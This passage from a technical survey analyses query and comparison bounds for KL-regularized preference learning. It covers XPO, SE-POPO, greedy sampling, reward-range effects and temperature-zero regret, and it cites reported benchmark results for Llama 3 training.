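The last term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average shortfall never falls below about ζ²/β, however many queries the learner makes. This has the same form as the two-output bound δ²/(8β), with δ replaced by ζ, the modelling error in the reward, which more data cannot remove. If ζ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the remaining shortfall is about 0.001, ten times smaller than ζ. If ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 0.25, five times larger than ζ. So the penalty makes a small modelling error nearly harmless only if ζ is well below β.

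The KL penalty does not protect against a badly wrong reward class. Suppose a property rises from 0 for the smallest molecules to 1 at medium size, then falls back to 0 for the largest. Any straight line fitted to this property is off by at least 0.5 somewhere, so ζ is at least 0.5. At β = 0.1, ζ²/β is then at least 2.5, which is more than the reward's range of 1.

The algorithm also requires the value of ζ, because it adds ζ to every bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses for ζ and choosing among them, which adds to the regret. A single badly predicted output can make ζ large, even if no good model ever produces that output. Hong and colleagues also assume that the noise in the scores rarely takes extreme values, and they warn that a KL penalty may not protect against reward errors that are occasionally very large.

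### When β is only a means to an end

The fast rate applies to the regularized value. The reduction in queries disappears if a developer wants the highest reward and uses the penalty only to make learning easier. In the earlier example, where a good output appears once in a million samples, the regularized optimum at β = 0.1 produces it only about 2% of the time, so learning that optimum precisely is of little use to a developer who wants that output.

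A smaller β brings the optimum closer to the best arm. With K arms and an equal reference probability for each, the optimum's average reward is at most β · log K below the best. To keep this gap within ε, the developer can set β to ε/log K. But with three or more arms, this β is less than ε, which is the slow regime, where the number of queries is again K/ε². Liu makes the same point for sequences of decisions, where β must be smaller by another factor of H.

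With a very strong penalty, by contrast, the reference model is already close to optimal before any training. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most 1/(8β). At β = 1.25, the reference model is within 0.1 of the optimum, so a learner can meet that target with no queries. The savings in queries matter most at intermediate β, when the developer has a separate reason to stay near the reference model, such as keeping outputs varied or fluent.

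Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest that the fast rate may explain why, in practice, language models trained with a KL penalty improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. The theory is consistent with this pattern but does not establish its cause. A pretrained model already produces many good answers and has learned useful features, and either could reduce the number of labels needed even without the penalty. Testing the explanation would require varying β and measuring how the number of labels needed to reach a fixed accuracy changes.

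SEIKO is far inside the slow regime. Uehara and colleagues aim to maximize expected reward without a penalty, and the values they report use β = 0.00001. At that weight, the fast regime for K arms starts only after K/β² queries, or 20 billion for two arms, while SEIKO's largest experiment used 15,360. At ε = 0.1, the formula 1/(βε) gives a million and 1/ε² gives 100. Using the curvature of the penalty in SEIKO's proof would therefore not improve the bound at this setting, and d²/ε² remains the relevant rate. Raising β to 0.1 would let a small problem enter the fast regime with far fewer queries, but it would also change which model counts as best.

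## Exploring with a language model when feedback is a comparison

A weak penalty makes it worthwhile to learn responses that the reference model almost never produces. A learner that samples only from its current model may take a very long time to see such a response even once. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen with a widely used method for training language models on comparisons. It then adds an exploration bonus that prevents this delay, and calls the resulting algorithm XPO.

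### Writing a response as a sequence of decisions

Xie and colleagues treat writing a response as a sequence of decisions, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The prompt is random, but after that each action determines the next state.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL penalties on the tokens add up to the KL penalty on the whole response. The reward r(y) applies to the whole response y and lies between 0 and R.

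Deterministic transitions give a useful identity. Let V(s) be the best regularized value attainable from state s onwards. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each token by

exp( [reward of the token + V(next state) − V(current state)] / β ).

Taking logarithms and adding along the response, the V of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

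β · log[p*(y)/p₀(y)] = r(y) − V*,

where V* is the best value attainable from the prompt. This is the earlier formula for p*, rearranged, but the derivation also covers processes in which rewards arrive along the way.

The identity fails when chance affects the process after the starting state. In a dice game, for example, a player chooses a move before the roll, so the probability of the move cannot depend on the roll, but the final reward does. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their results to processes in which only the starting state is random.

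### Direct preference optimization

The older way to train on comparisons has two stages. Developers fit a reward function to the labels, then train the language model on that function. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages. Subtracting the identity for one response from the identity for another removes V*:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · log[p*(y₁)/p₀(y₁)] − β · log[p*(y₂)/p₀(y₂)].

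The right side contains only model probabilities, which a program can compute. Any model p thus has an implied reward difference for every pair of responses, and the Bradley-Terry model turns that difference into a predicted chance of winning. DPO adjusts p to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For a comparison in which y₊ beat y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β · log[p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β · log[p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)] ).

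Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The implied reward difference is 0.1 · log 4 ≈ 0.14, so the model predicts that the preferred response wins 53% of the time. A prediction of 73% requires an implied difference of 1, which means the ratio of the two probabilities must change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The original DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, gets a preference label for them, and retrains on all labels so far. In practice, developers usually run a few rounds with a large batch of comparisons in each, which is called iterative DPO.

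### How online DPO can miss a good response

Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two possible responses, a plain one with reward ½ and a good one with reward 1. The reference model p₀ produces the good one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between p₀ and the optimum p*.

At first, nearly every query compares the plain response with itself. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every model, so the label carries no information and the models tie. The proof breaks the tie in favour of p₀. Gradient training that starts from p₀ would also stay there, because the loss is flat.

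Each round has about a 2 · exp(−1/(8β)) chance of including the good response, so the response takes about ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds on average to appear. There is about a 37% chance that it has not appeared by then, in which case every model so far is at least 1/8 below the best value. This is the paper's Proposition 2.1, which holds for β below about 0.087.

| Penalty weight β | Good response in reference samples | Rounds that online DPO can waste |
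|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | about 36 billion |

The bound of 1/8 is conservative. At β = 0.01, the optimum has value 0.875 and the reference model has value 0.5, so the actual shortfall is 0.375.

The reference model also gets worse from row to row. If the good response appeared once in 518 samples in every row, the wait would be about 260 rounds at any β. A smaller β matters because it makes rarer responses worth learning, such as the output in the earlier example that appears once in a million samples.

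This does not contradict results that prove logarithmic regret without a bonus, because those bounds can be very large when β is small. The bound for comparisons in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, and the later bound of Wang and colleagues contains exp(2/β).

### The bonus in XPO

XPO changes online DPO in two ways. Each query compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model, instead of two from the current model. Training then minimises

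(DPO loss on all comparisons) + α · (sum of log p(ỹ) over the reference responses ỹ in those comparisons),

where α is a small positive number. The second term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already produces. In existing DPO code, it takes one extra line.

This term acts as optimism because of the same identity, which gives

V* = r(ỹ) − β · log[p*(ỹ)/p₀(ỹ)].

The reward r(ỹ) and the reference probability p₀(ỹ) don't depend on which candidate model is correct, so a candidate that gives ỹ a lower probability implies a higher attainable value. Among models that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks the one that implies the highest attainable value.

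In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, the first comparison almost certainly pairs the plain response with itself, so p₀ and p* have equal DPO losses. The plain response's log-probability is about 0 under p₀ and −37.5 under p*. XPO favors the lower value, so it switches to p* after one round, while online DPO may need 134,000 rounds.

Suppose instead that the rare response also has reward ½. XPO makes the same switch, but the new model wrongly predicts that the rare response beats the plain one 62% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. On average, each comparison adds 0.031 more to this model's loss than to p₀'s, while the bonus lowers its objective by 37.5α. If α is below about 0.0008, the extra loss outweighs the bonus and XPO eventually returns to p₀.

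The fixed comparison partner is essential because if both responses came from the current model, the learner would keep comparing the rare response with itself and would not find its mistake. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses from the current model can prevent exploration at small β, even when the reference model has good coverage.

The form of the bonus matters too. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, a bonus that directly rewards a high regularized value leads to the same models as no bonus. This is because adding a constant to every reward increases the value without changing any comparison or model. XPO's bonus depends on probabilities, which such a constant does not affect. The paper's own framework, which favours rarely sampled responses, includes XPO's bonus as a special case.

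### What XPO guarantees

Let N be the number of candidate models and let V bound the size of β · log[p(y)/p₀(y)] for every candidate and response. If p* is among the candidates, then after T comparisons the best of XPO's models has a shortfall of at most order

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log N / T),

ignoring logarithms of T. Picking out that best model takes validation data, which T does not include. The proof bounds the average shortfall, so the mixture of all the models avoids this extra cost.

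The new quantity, C, is the coverability of the candidate models. It compares the candidates with the single distribution that covers them best, whereas ordinary coverage compares them with the reference model. Formally, C is the smallest number for which some distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate gives it. For one prompt, C is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate gives each response.

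In the two-response problem, each response has probability close to 1 under one of the two candidates, so the coverability C is about 2. The reference model's coverage coefficient, by contrast, is 268,000 at β = 0.01. Running XPO doesn't require knowing the distribution that covers the candidates best. But coverability can also be large. For example, C is a million if the class contains a million models that each always produce a different response.

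The proof splits the shortfall of a model p into two parts:

1. β times the difference between the average log-probabilities that p and p* give to reference responses.
2. The amount by which p's implied rewards overstate the advantage of its own responses over reference responses.

The bonus controls the first part. The second part is a prediction error on pairs with one response from p and one from the reference model, the same kind of pair that the next query compares. Since p fits the earlier labels, this error can be large only if p gives high probability to responses that earlier models rarely produced, and coverability limits how often that can happen.

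Solving for T gives about

(V + R)² · e^(4R) · C · log N / ε²

comparisons for a shortfall of ε. With V = R = 1, the two-response problem needs about 19,000 comparisons for ε = 1/8, ignoring constants and logarithms of T. This figure is the same at β = 0.01 and β = 0.005, whereas online DPO's wait grows from 134,000 to 36 billion rounds. The dependence on ε is still 1/ε². Xie and colleagues expect that a strong penalty would allow a faster rate, but they do not prove one.

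The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective. The bonus makes the objective non-convex even for simple models, so training can stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to get harder to find as β approaches zero, which is where the theorem shows the largest advantage over online DPO.

### How XPO performed

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts in each round. Another language model supplied the preference labels. They compared XPO with iterative DPO in the same setup. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's responses to a baseline's, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

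| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

After three rounds, XPO leads by about two points on both chat benchmarks and three on mathematics. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the chat results by three to four points, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat benchmark. For comparison, an existing model from the same pipeline scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Its developers generated eight responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst.

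The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. It drew both responses from the current model, a choice the paper warns against, and applied the bonus to those responses. The bonus weight was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third.

Li, Oh and Li retested XPO against DPO on two models, with a reward model as judge. XPO's win rate against the untrained model was 79.7% on Mistral, compared with 78.4% for DPO, and 72.4% on Llama 3, compared with 73.1% for DPO. Neither SELM nor VPO, two similar bonus methods they also tested, beat DPO on both models. All three versions of their own bonus beat it on both, by one to three points. So far, the evidence for XPO's advantage is mainly theoretical.

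### Why a large reward range is a problem

The factor e^(4R) in XPO's query count is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. A reward range of 5 is not extreme, since the rewards of a correct and a wrong answer differ by 4.6 if the correct one wins 99% of the time, and by 9.2 if it wins 99.99% of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that such lopsided preferences are common, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

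The exponential comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is z. The label is a coin flip with winning probability σ(z) and variance σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For the Bradley-Terry model, this variance is also the statistical information that one label provides about z, and it shrinks like e^(−z). Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 divided by the variance:

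| Reward gap | Better response wins | Variance of the label | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

At a reward gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Almost every label is the same, so the learner has to wait for the rare exceptions to tell whether the gap is 9, 10 or 11.

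This calculation accounts for a factor of e^R. A standard proof gives e^(2R) because it divides errors in winning probability by the lowest slope of the curve, about e^(−R), to convert them into errors in reward, and then squares the result. XPO's e^(4R) is larger, so part of it may come from the analysis. Xie and colleagues still describe exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and note that every earlier guarantee had it.

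A learner has to identify the best of the good responses, which have similar rewards. It doesn't have to measure exactly how much better the best response is than a terrible one. If it can compare good responses with each other, the labels stay informative.

### Changing the comparison partner

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and the learner wants to choose between two responses, with rewards 9 and 10, by comparing each with a partner response. If the partner has reward 0, as a poor reference response might, the two responses win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and each needs about 28,000 comparisons before the difference in winning rates equals one standard error. If the partner has reward 9, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and each needs about eight comparisons to reach the same point.

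The difficulty is that the learner doesn't start with a good partner. SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, builds one in stages:

1. Use the reference model as the partner.
2. Run a subroutine called POPO for T rounds. Each query compares a response from the current model with one from the partner.
3. Make the mixture of POPO's T models the new partner.
4. Repeat until POPO has run about R times, and return the last mixture.

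POPO adds an optimistic bonus to the DPO loss. The bonus favours models whose implied rewards predict a high chance of beating the partner, whereas XPO's favours models that imply a high value. POPO's guarantee is therefore about winning rates. Its average winning rate against the partner is below that of the best model by at most order √(d · log N / T), plus a term proportional to β. This bound has no factor that depends on R.

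Low regret in winning rates is useful even when the partner is poor. Suppose the best response beats the partner almost every time, and POPO finds one whose winning rate is 5 percentage points lower, or about 95%. That response's reward is about 2.9 higher than the partner's. It may still be far below the best response's reward, but the response is a much better partner for the next stage.

Once the partner is close to the best, winning rates translate well into rewards. Let y′ be the partner's response, y the learner's and y* the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that if r(y) is at most 1 above r(y′), then

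r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The factor is 20R instead of an exponential. The condition fails only when the learner's response beats the partner's by more than 1. In the early stages, such an improvement is the progress the algorithm needs. In the last stage, it is rarely possible because the partner's own responses are mostly within 1 of the best.

The full algorithm needs at most about

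d · R⁷ · log N / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms. The seventh power builds up over the proof. Each stage can fail on a share of prompts of order R · √(d · log N / T), and over R stages this share grows to R² times the square root. A failure can lose a reward of up to R, so the final shortfall is of order R³ · √(d · log N / T). Solving for T gives R⁶, and the R stages contribute one more factor of R.

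This theorem answers the question that Xie and colleagues raised, but it is not directly comparable with their result. It measures the shortfall in plain reward, without the KL penalty, and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. It also assumes that winning probabilities are linear in d known features of a pair of responses. This differs from assuming a linear reward, because the logistic function of a linear reward is generally not linear. An appendix replaces the assumption with a more general measure of complexity, similar in purpose to the eluder dimension.

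### How SE-POPO performed

The experiments used three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the annotator. After the third round, the results were:

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
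| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

The first two columns use the reward model from training as the judge, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a different one. SE-POPO scored highest in every column, but its leads over XPO in the first two are only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs. The largest lead is on AlpacaEval 2. Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights for XPO and SE-POPO based on AlpacaEval performance. DPO has no such weight to tune, so the comparison with it somewhat favours the bonus methods.

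Both bonus methods also produced longer responses than DPO. Chen and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the bonus, which lowers the probability of sampled responses. Longer responses have more tokens whose probabilities training can reduce. The full bonus has another term that might counteract this, but the tested version omits it because it requires new samples during training, which they found too slow.

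The main comparison does not test the new choice of partner, because all three methods drew both responses from the current model and differed only in the bonus. A separate experiment with ordinary iterative DPO comes closer to testing it. That experiment compared drawing both responses from the current model with drawing one of them from the initial model. After two rounds, the win rates against the initial model were almost equal, at 87.0% and 86.8% respectively. After three rounds, they were 91.2% and 89.4%.

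Average reward, on the reward model's own scale, differed more. After two rounds it was −3.35 with both responses from the current model and −4.09 with one from the initial model. For the third round, the paper gives −2.63 for the first setup and −0.02 for the second. These numbers appear to be swapped, since the main results give −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current model, and the discussion says that version kept improving. With the numbers exchanged, the result fits the theory, because a model compared against a weak partner soon wins most comparisons and then learns little from further labels.

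None of these experiments varies the reward range, so they do not test whether the number of labels grows exponentially or polynomially with R.

### Do comparisons cost more than scores?

For two responses of equal reward, n comparisons estimate the reward difference with variance 4/n. If a learner instead requests n scores, half for each response, and each score has noise of standard deviation s, the variance is 4s²/n. A comparison between equally good responses is therefore as informative as a score with noise of standard deviation 1. That is a lot of noise if rewards range from 0 to 1, and scores with noise of 0.1 would require only a hundredth as many queries. At a reward gap of 5, a comparison is only as informative as a score with noise of about 6.

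Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give a general method for replacing scores with comparisons. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They place an interface between the annotators and any algorithm that expects scores. The interface fixes one baseline output and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm requests the score of an output, the interface proceeds as follows:

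1. If it has already returned a score for this output, it returns the same number.
2. If all remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better the output is than the baseline, it returns that difference without a query.
3. Otherwise it requests many comparisons of the output with the baseline, converts the winning rate into a reward difference, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

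The returned scores are all relative to the baseline, but this does not change which model is best. The algorithm generates exactly as many outputs as it would with real scores. The third step happens only when an output is surprising, so the eluder dimension limits how often annotators are needed.

Let κ be the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward differences. If the scoring algorithm tolerates reward errors of order ε, the number of comparisons is about

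d² / (κ² · ε²),

where d is now the eluder dimension. Apart from κ, this is the familiar count for a linear reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model with R = 1, κ is 0.197 and 1/κ² is 26, a constant factor. With R = 5, it is about 23,000. The paper's conclusion that comparisons add little or no cost therefore applies to the number of generated outputs, but for labels it holds only when the reward range is small.

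The next table shows only the factor in each query count that depends on R. It can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the other factors and the assumptions differ.

| Method | Factor | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues | e^R | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| Interface of Wang, Liu and Jin | 1/κ² | 26 | 23,000 | 490 million |
| XPO | e^(4R) | 55 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
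| SE-POPO | R⁷ | 1 | 78,000 | 10 million |

SE-POPO's polynomial is far below XPO's exponential at R = 5 and R = 10. But a bound that grew only as e^R would be smaller than R⁷ until R reaches about 21, where the better response would lose less than once in a billion comparisons. At realistic ranges, SE-POPO therefore contributes more through its improving partner than through the exact power of R.

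The size of R also depends on the annotators, because the Bradley-Terry model measures rewards in units of their consistency. If annotators become more careful, the better response wins more often and all reward differences grow. This helps a learner with a good partner but harms one whose partner stays poor. Suppose the differences in the earlier example double, so that the two good responses differ by 2 and the poor partner is 18 below the worse of them. With a partner close to the good responses, the learner needs about two comparisons of each good response instead of eight. With the poor partner, it needs about 100 million instead of 28,000.

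If annotators always choose the better response, their labels show only the order of the rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that such labels do not always determine the optimal regularized model. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same labels as 0, 0.9 and 1. With β = 0.25 and a reference model that produces all three responses equally often, the optimal model produces the middle response 12% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. The labels are enough to find the single best response, but the optimal model also depends on how much the rewards differ, which a learner can infer only from how often annotators disagree.

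## When sampling without an exploration bonus is enough

XPO needs its bonus because a weak penalty makes very rare responses worth learning. A stronger penalty keeps the best model closer to the reference model, so ordinary sampling turns up the important responses often enough. Wu, Shi and colleagues proved this for comparisons in October 2025, in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Each round of their method has four steps:

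1. Sample one response from the current model and one from the reference model. In the first round, both come from the reference model.
2. Ask which response is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all labels so far by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that makes those labels most probable.
4. Take the best model for the fitted reward, with the usual KL penalty, as the next current model.

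The method is greedy because step 4 uses the fitted reward without a bonus. The model still samples at random and doesn't always produce its top response. Leaving out the bonus also saves computation because it avoids estimating uncertainty, which is often impractical for a large class of reward functions.

Without a penalty, greedy learning can fail badly. In the earlier two-armed example, one unlucky trial leaves the learner with an estimate of ½ for the worse arm and 0 for the better one, and it never tries the better arm again. With a penalty of β = 0.25 and a reference model that picks both arms equally often, the learner still picks the better arm with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 12%, and soon corrects its estimate. At β = 0.05 the probability is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), about 1 in 22,000, so the penalty hardly helps.

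### Why every candidate stays near the reference

Suppose all candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every model the learner might use then has the form

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(f(y)/β) / Z,

where f is a reward function with values between 0 and 1. The exponential lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of that exponential over samples from the reference model, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

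exp(−1/β) ≤ p(y)/p₀(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

At β = 1, a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time has a probability between 0.37% and 2.7% under every candidate. At β = 0.1, a candidate's probability for a response can differ from the reference model's by up to a factor of about 22,000 in either direction, so a mistaken reward could reduce the probability of the same response to 1 in 2.2 million. The probabilities that two candidates give to the same response can differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β).

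This bound replaces optimism in the regret proof. As before, the shortfall in a round is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under a model partway between the learner's model and the optimum. The learner never samples from that in-between model, a problem KL-UCB handled with its bonus. Here, the in-between model is the optimum for some reward between 0 and 1, so its probabilities are at most exp(2/β) times those of the learner's model. The average squared error under the in-between model is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average under the learner's model. The errors on the sampled pairs then add up to the eluder dimension times a logarithm, as in the proof for KL-UCB.

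For Bradley-Terry preferences, Wu and colleagues obtain a regret of at most

(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension for differences in reward, N is the number of candidate rewards, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For fixed β, regret grows like log T, which converts to about 1/ε comparisons. The regret counts only the current model's response, not the reference model's response it is compared with.

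### Fixed comparisons without pessimism

The same argument works for a fixed set of comparisons. The learner fits the reward once and trains on it, without subtracting any uncertainty. For Bradley-Terry preferences, a shortfall of at most ε takes

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the reference model and its probability in the data. If the reference model produced the data, C is about 1. Since every candidate optimum stays near the reference model, data that cover the reference model also cover all the candidates.

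With β = 1, C = 1, log(N/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 120,000 comparisons. At that β, the untrained reference model is already within 0.125 of the optimum. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the count to about 8 × 10¹³, so the theorem does not justify dropping pessimism when the penalty is weak.

### Preferences without a reward

No reward function fits preferences that form a cycle. Wu and colleagues handle such preferences with a game in which two players each choose a model and one response from each is compared. The first player's payoff is the probability that its model's response is preferred, minus β times its model's KL divergence from the reference model, plus β times the KL divergence of the opponent's model from the reference. The second player tries to minimize this payoff.

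The game has a single equilibrium, a pair of models from which neither player gains by switching. Both players use the same model, which satisfies

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(P(y beats p)/β) / Z,

where P(y beats p) is the chance that y beats a random response from p. If each of three responses in a cycle beats the next one 80% of the time and the reference model produces all three equally often, so does the equilibrium, because each response then wins half its comparisons on average.

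This is the formula for p* with the reward replaced by a win probability, which also lies between 0 and 1, so the bounded-ratio lemma applies unchanged. The learner fits a preference function, computes the equilibrium under that function, and samples from it. The learner's shortfall is how far its payoff falls below the equilibrium value when the opponent plays the best reply.

Regret again grows like log T and the offline count like 1/ε. Earlier work on general preferences had only 1/ε². But the factor in front of d · log(NT/δ) is now

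(4/β) · exp(3/β) · (4 · exp(6/β)/β² + 1).

It is larger because the opponent's best reply is another model that the learner doesn't sample from, and controlling it requires applying the lemma several more times. The offline count has the factor (8/β) · (exp(2/β) + 4 · exp(8/β)/β²) instead of (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1).

| Penalty weight β | exp(1/β) | Regret factor, Bradley-Terry | Regret factor, general preferences |
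|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 130,000 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 130,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The paper's two regret theorems show only a factor of exp(1/β). The full regret factors in the table come from its proofs.

### Agreement with the delay in online DPO

These factors are large enough for logarithmic regret to be consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can waste exponentially many rounds. In their two-response problem, the greedy method, like online DPO, starts from the reference model, so it compares the plain response with itself until the good one appears, which takes on the order of exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds with a shortfall of 0.375 in each, so the regret reaches about 50,000 before the first useful label.

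At this β, the factor in the greedy bound is about 8 × 10⁸⁹, so the bound is consistent with such a loss. For any fixed β, regret eventually grows like log T, but the constant multiplying log T grows exponentially as β falls.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In the two-response problem, the greedy method can suffer regret of order exp(1/(8β)) if the learner breaks ties in favour of the reference model. Some exponential factor is therefore unavoidable for this method, although the exponent could be much smaller than 2/β.

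The exponential factor is large enough to matter in practice. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) put the penalty weight β in standard language-model training between 0.01 and 0.1. If rewards range from 0 to 1, exp(1/β) is at least 22,000.

But the worst case arises only when good responses are very rare. If the reference model already writes good answers 5% of the time, no model can produce them more than 20 times as often, whatever the value of β. In the greedy method, one response in each pair always comes from the reference model, so good answers keep appearing in at least one comparison in twenty. This may partly explain why XPO's bonus made so little difference in experiments with language models.

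The simulations by Wu and colleagues cover only strong penalties. With β set to 1, they ran each method five times on prompts with five random features and six possible responses. Greedy sampling converged at nearly the same rate as two levels of optimism but ended with slightly higher regret. It also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. Even at β = 1/3, exp(1/β) is only about 20, and with six responses none is likely to be very rare. If the code follows the paper's description, the simulated rewards average about 3, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes.

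### When the greedy bound is the better one

For scores, the greedy bound can even be smaller than the one for optimism. The 2026 theorem of Wang and colleagues removes the eluder dimension altogether. Their method fits the reward to all past scores by least squares and samples from the best model for it. Its regret is of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof uses the bounded ratio between candidates more directly. After t rounds, the fitted reward has an average squared error of about log(N)/t on the models used so far. Each of those models is within a factor of exp(2/β) of the in-between model, so the error on the in-between model is at most about exp(2/β) · log(N)/t. Summing this bound over T rounds gives a total proportional to log T, without counting surprises.

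In an earlier example, one of A outputs has reward 1 and the rest have reward ½, and finding the special output takes about A queries, but the new bound depends on A only through log A. With a million outputs, a uniform reference model and β = 1, the best model produces the special output less than twice in a million samples on average, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing.

The greedy bound has a factor of exp(2/β) · log T where KL-UCB's bound has the eluder dimension. After 10,000 queries, the greedy bound is smaller if the eluder dimension exceeds about 68 at β = 1, 27,000 at β = 0.25, or 4 billion at β = 0.1. As the penalty weakens, the better guarantee therefore shifts from greedy sampling to KL-UCB's optimism. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't settle which method performs better.

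Assuming better data can also avoid the exponential factor. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) also use a greedy model for the first response, but draw the second from a separate model that they assume covers the features well. They state a regret of order (log T)²/β or √T, whichever is smaller, with no exponential factor in 1/β. The logarithmic bound does have a factor of d⁴, where d is the number of features.

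### Asking only for the best response

A developer who uses the fitted reward to select one answer doesn't need the optimal probabilities of the others. Suppose A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's, the learner estimates the difference as 0.5, and the reference model produces both equally often. At β = 0.25, the learner's model produces A 88% of the time, while the optimal model would produce it 83% of the time. This makes the learner's regularized value about 0.002 lower than the optimum. More labels would reduce that gap, but the developer doesn't need them to select A, because the learner already ranks it first.

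*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures temperature-zero regret, which depends only on which response the fitted reward ranks first for each prompt. This regret is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the top-ranked response, averaged over prompts. Temperature controls how randomly a language model samples, and at zero the model always produces its top response. The learner still collects comparisons by random sampling, and here it draws both responses from the usual random model.

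The theorems require the true reward to be among the candidates and the set of candidates to be compact, a technical condition that bounded weights can satisfy. They also require a margin: under every candidate reward, and for almost every prompt, the best response must beat the second best by at least some fixed Δ. With n comparisons of responses from the reference model, the expected temperature-zero regret is then at most

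2 · Δ_max · N · exp(−cn).

Reaching a loss of ε takes about log(2 · Δ_max · N/ε)/c comparisons, where Δ_max is the largest possible loss, N is now a covering number and c is a positive constant. In the online setting, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues.

The proof has four steps:

1. If two candidate rewards differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere, they have the same best response for almost every prompt. Compactness then leaves only finitely many different rules for choosing the best response. The average loss from a wrong rule therefore cannot be arbitrarily small.
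2. A candidate with a wrong rule must also predict comparisons worse than the true reward, by at least some fixed amount γ in average log loss. If it predicted them equally well, it would match the true reward on every response the reference model can produce.
3. The chance that n random labels nevertheless favour such a candidate falls exponentially with n, much as a biased coin becomes less and less likely to mislead over many tosses.
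4. Online, the bounded-ratio lemma ensures that the current model still samples every pair at a fixed fraction of the reference model's rate. The chance of a wrong ranking therefore falls exponentially in every round, and the sum of these chances is finite.

Classical bandit regret counts every poor arm the learner tries, so it is of order log T when the gaps are fixed. Temperature-zero regret can stay bounded because it doesn't count the poor responses sampled during learning.

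### Unknown constants and near ties

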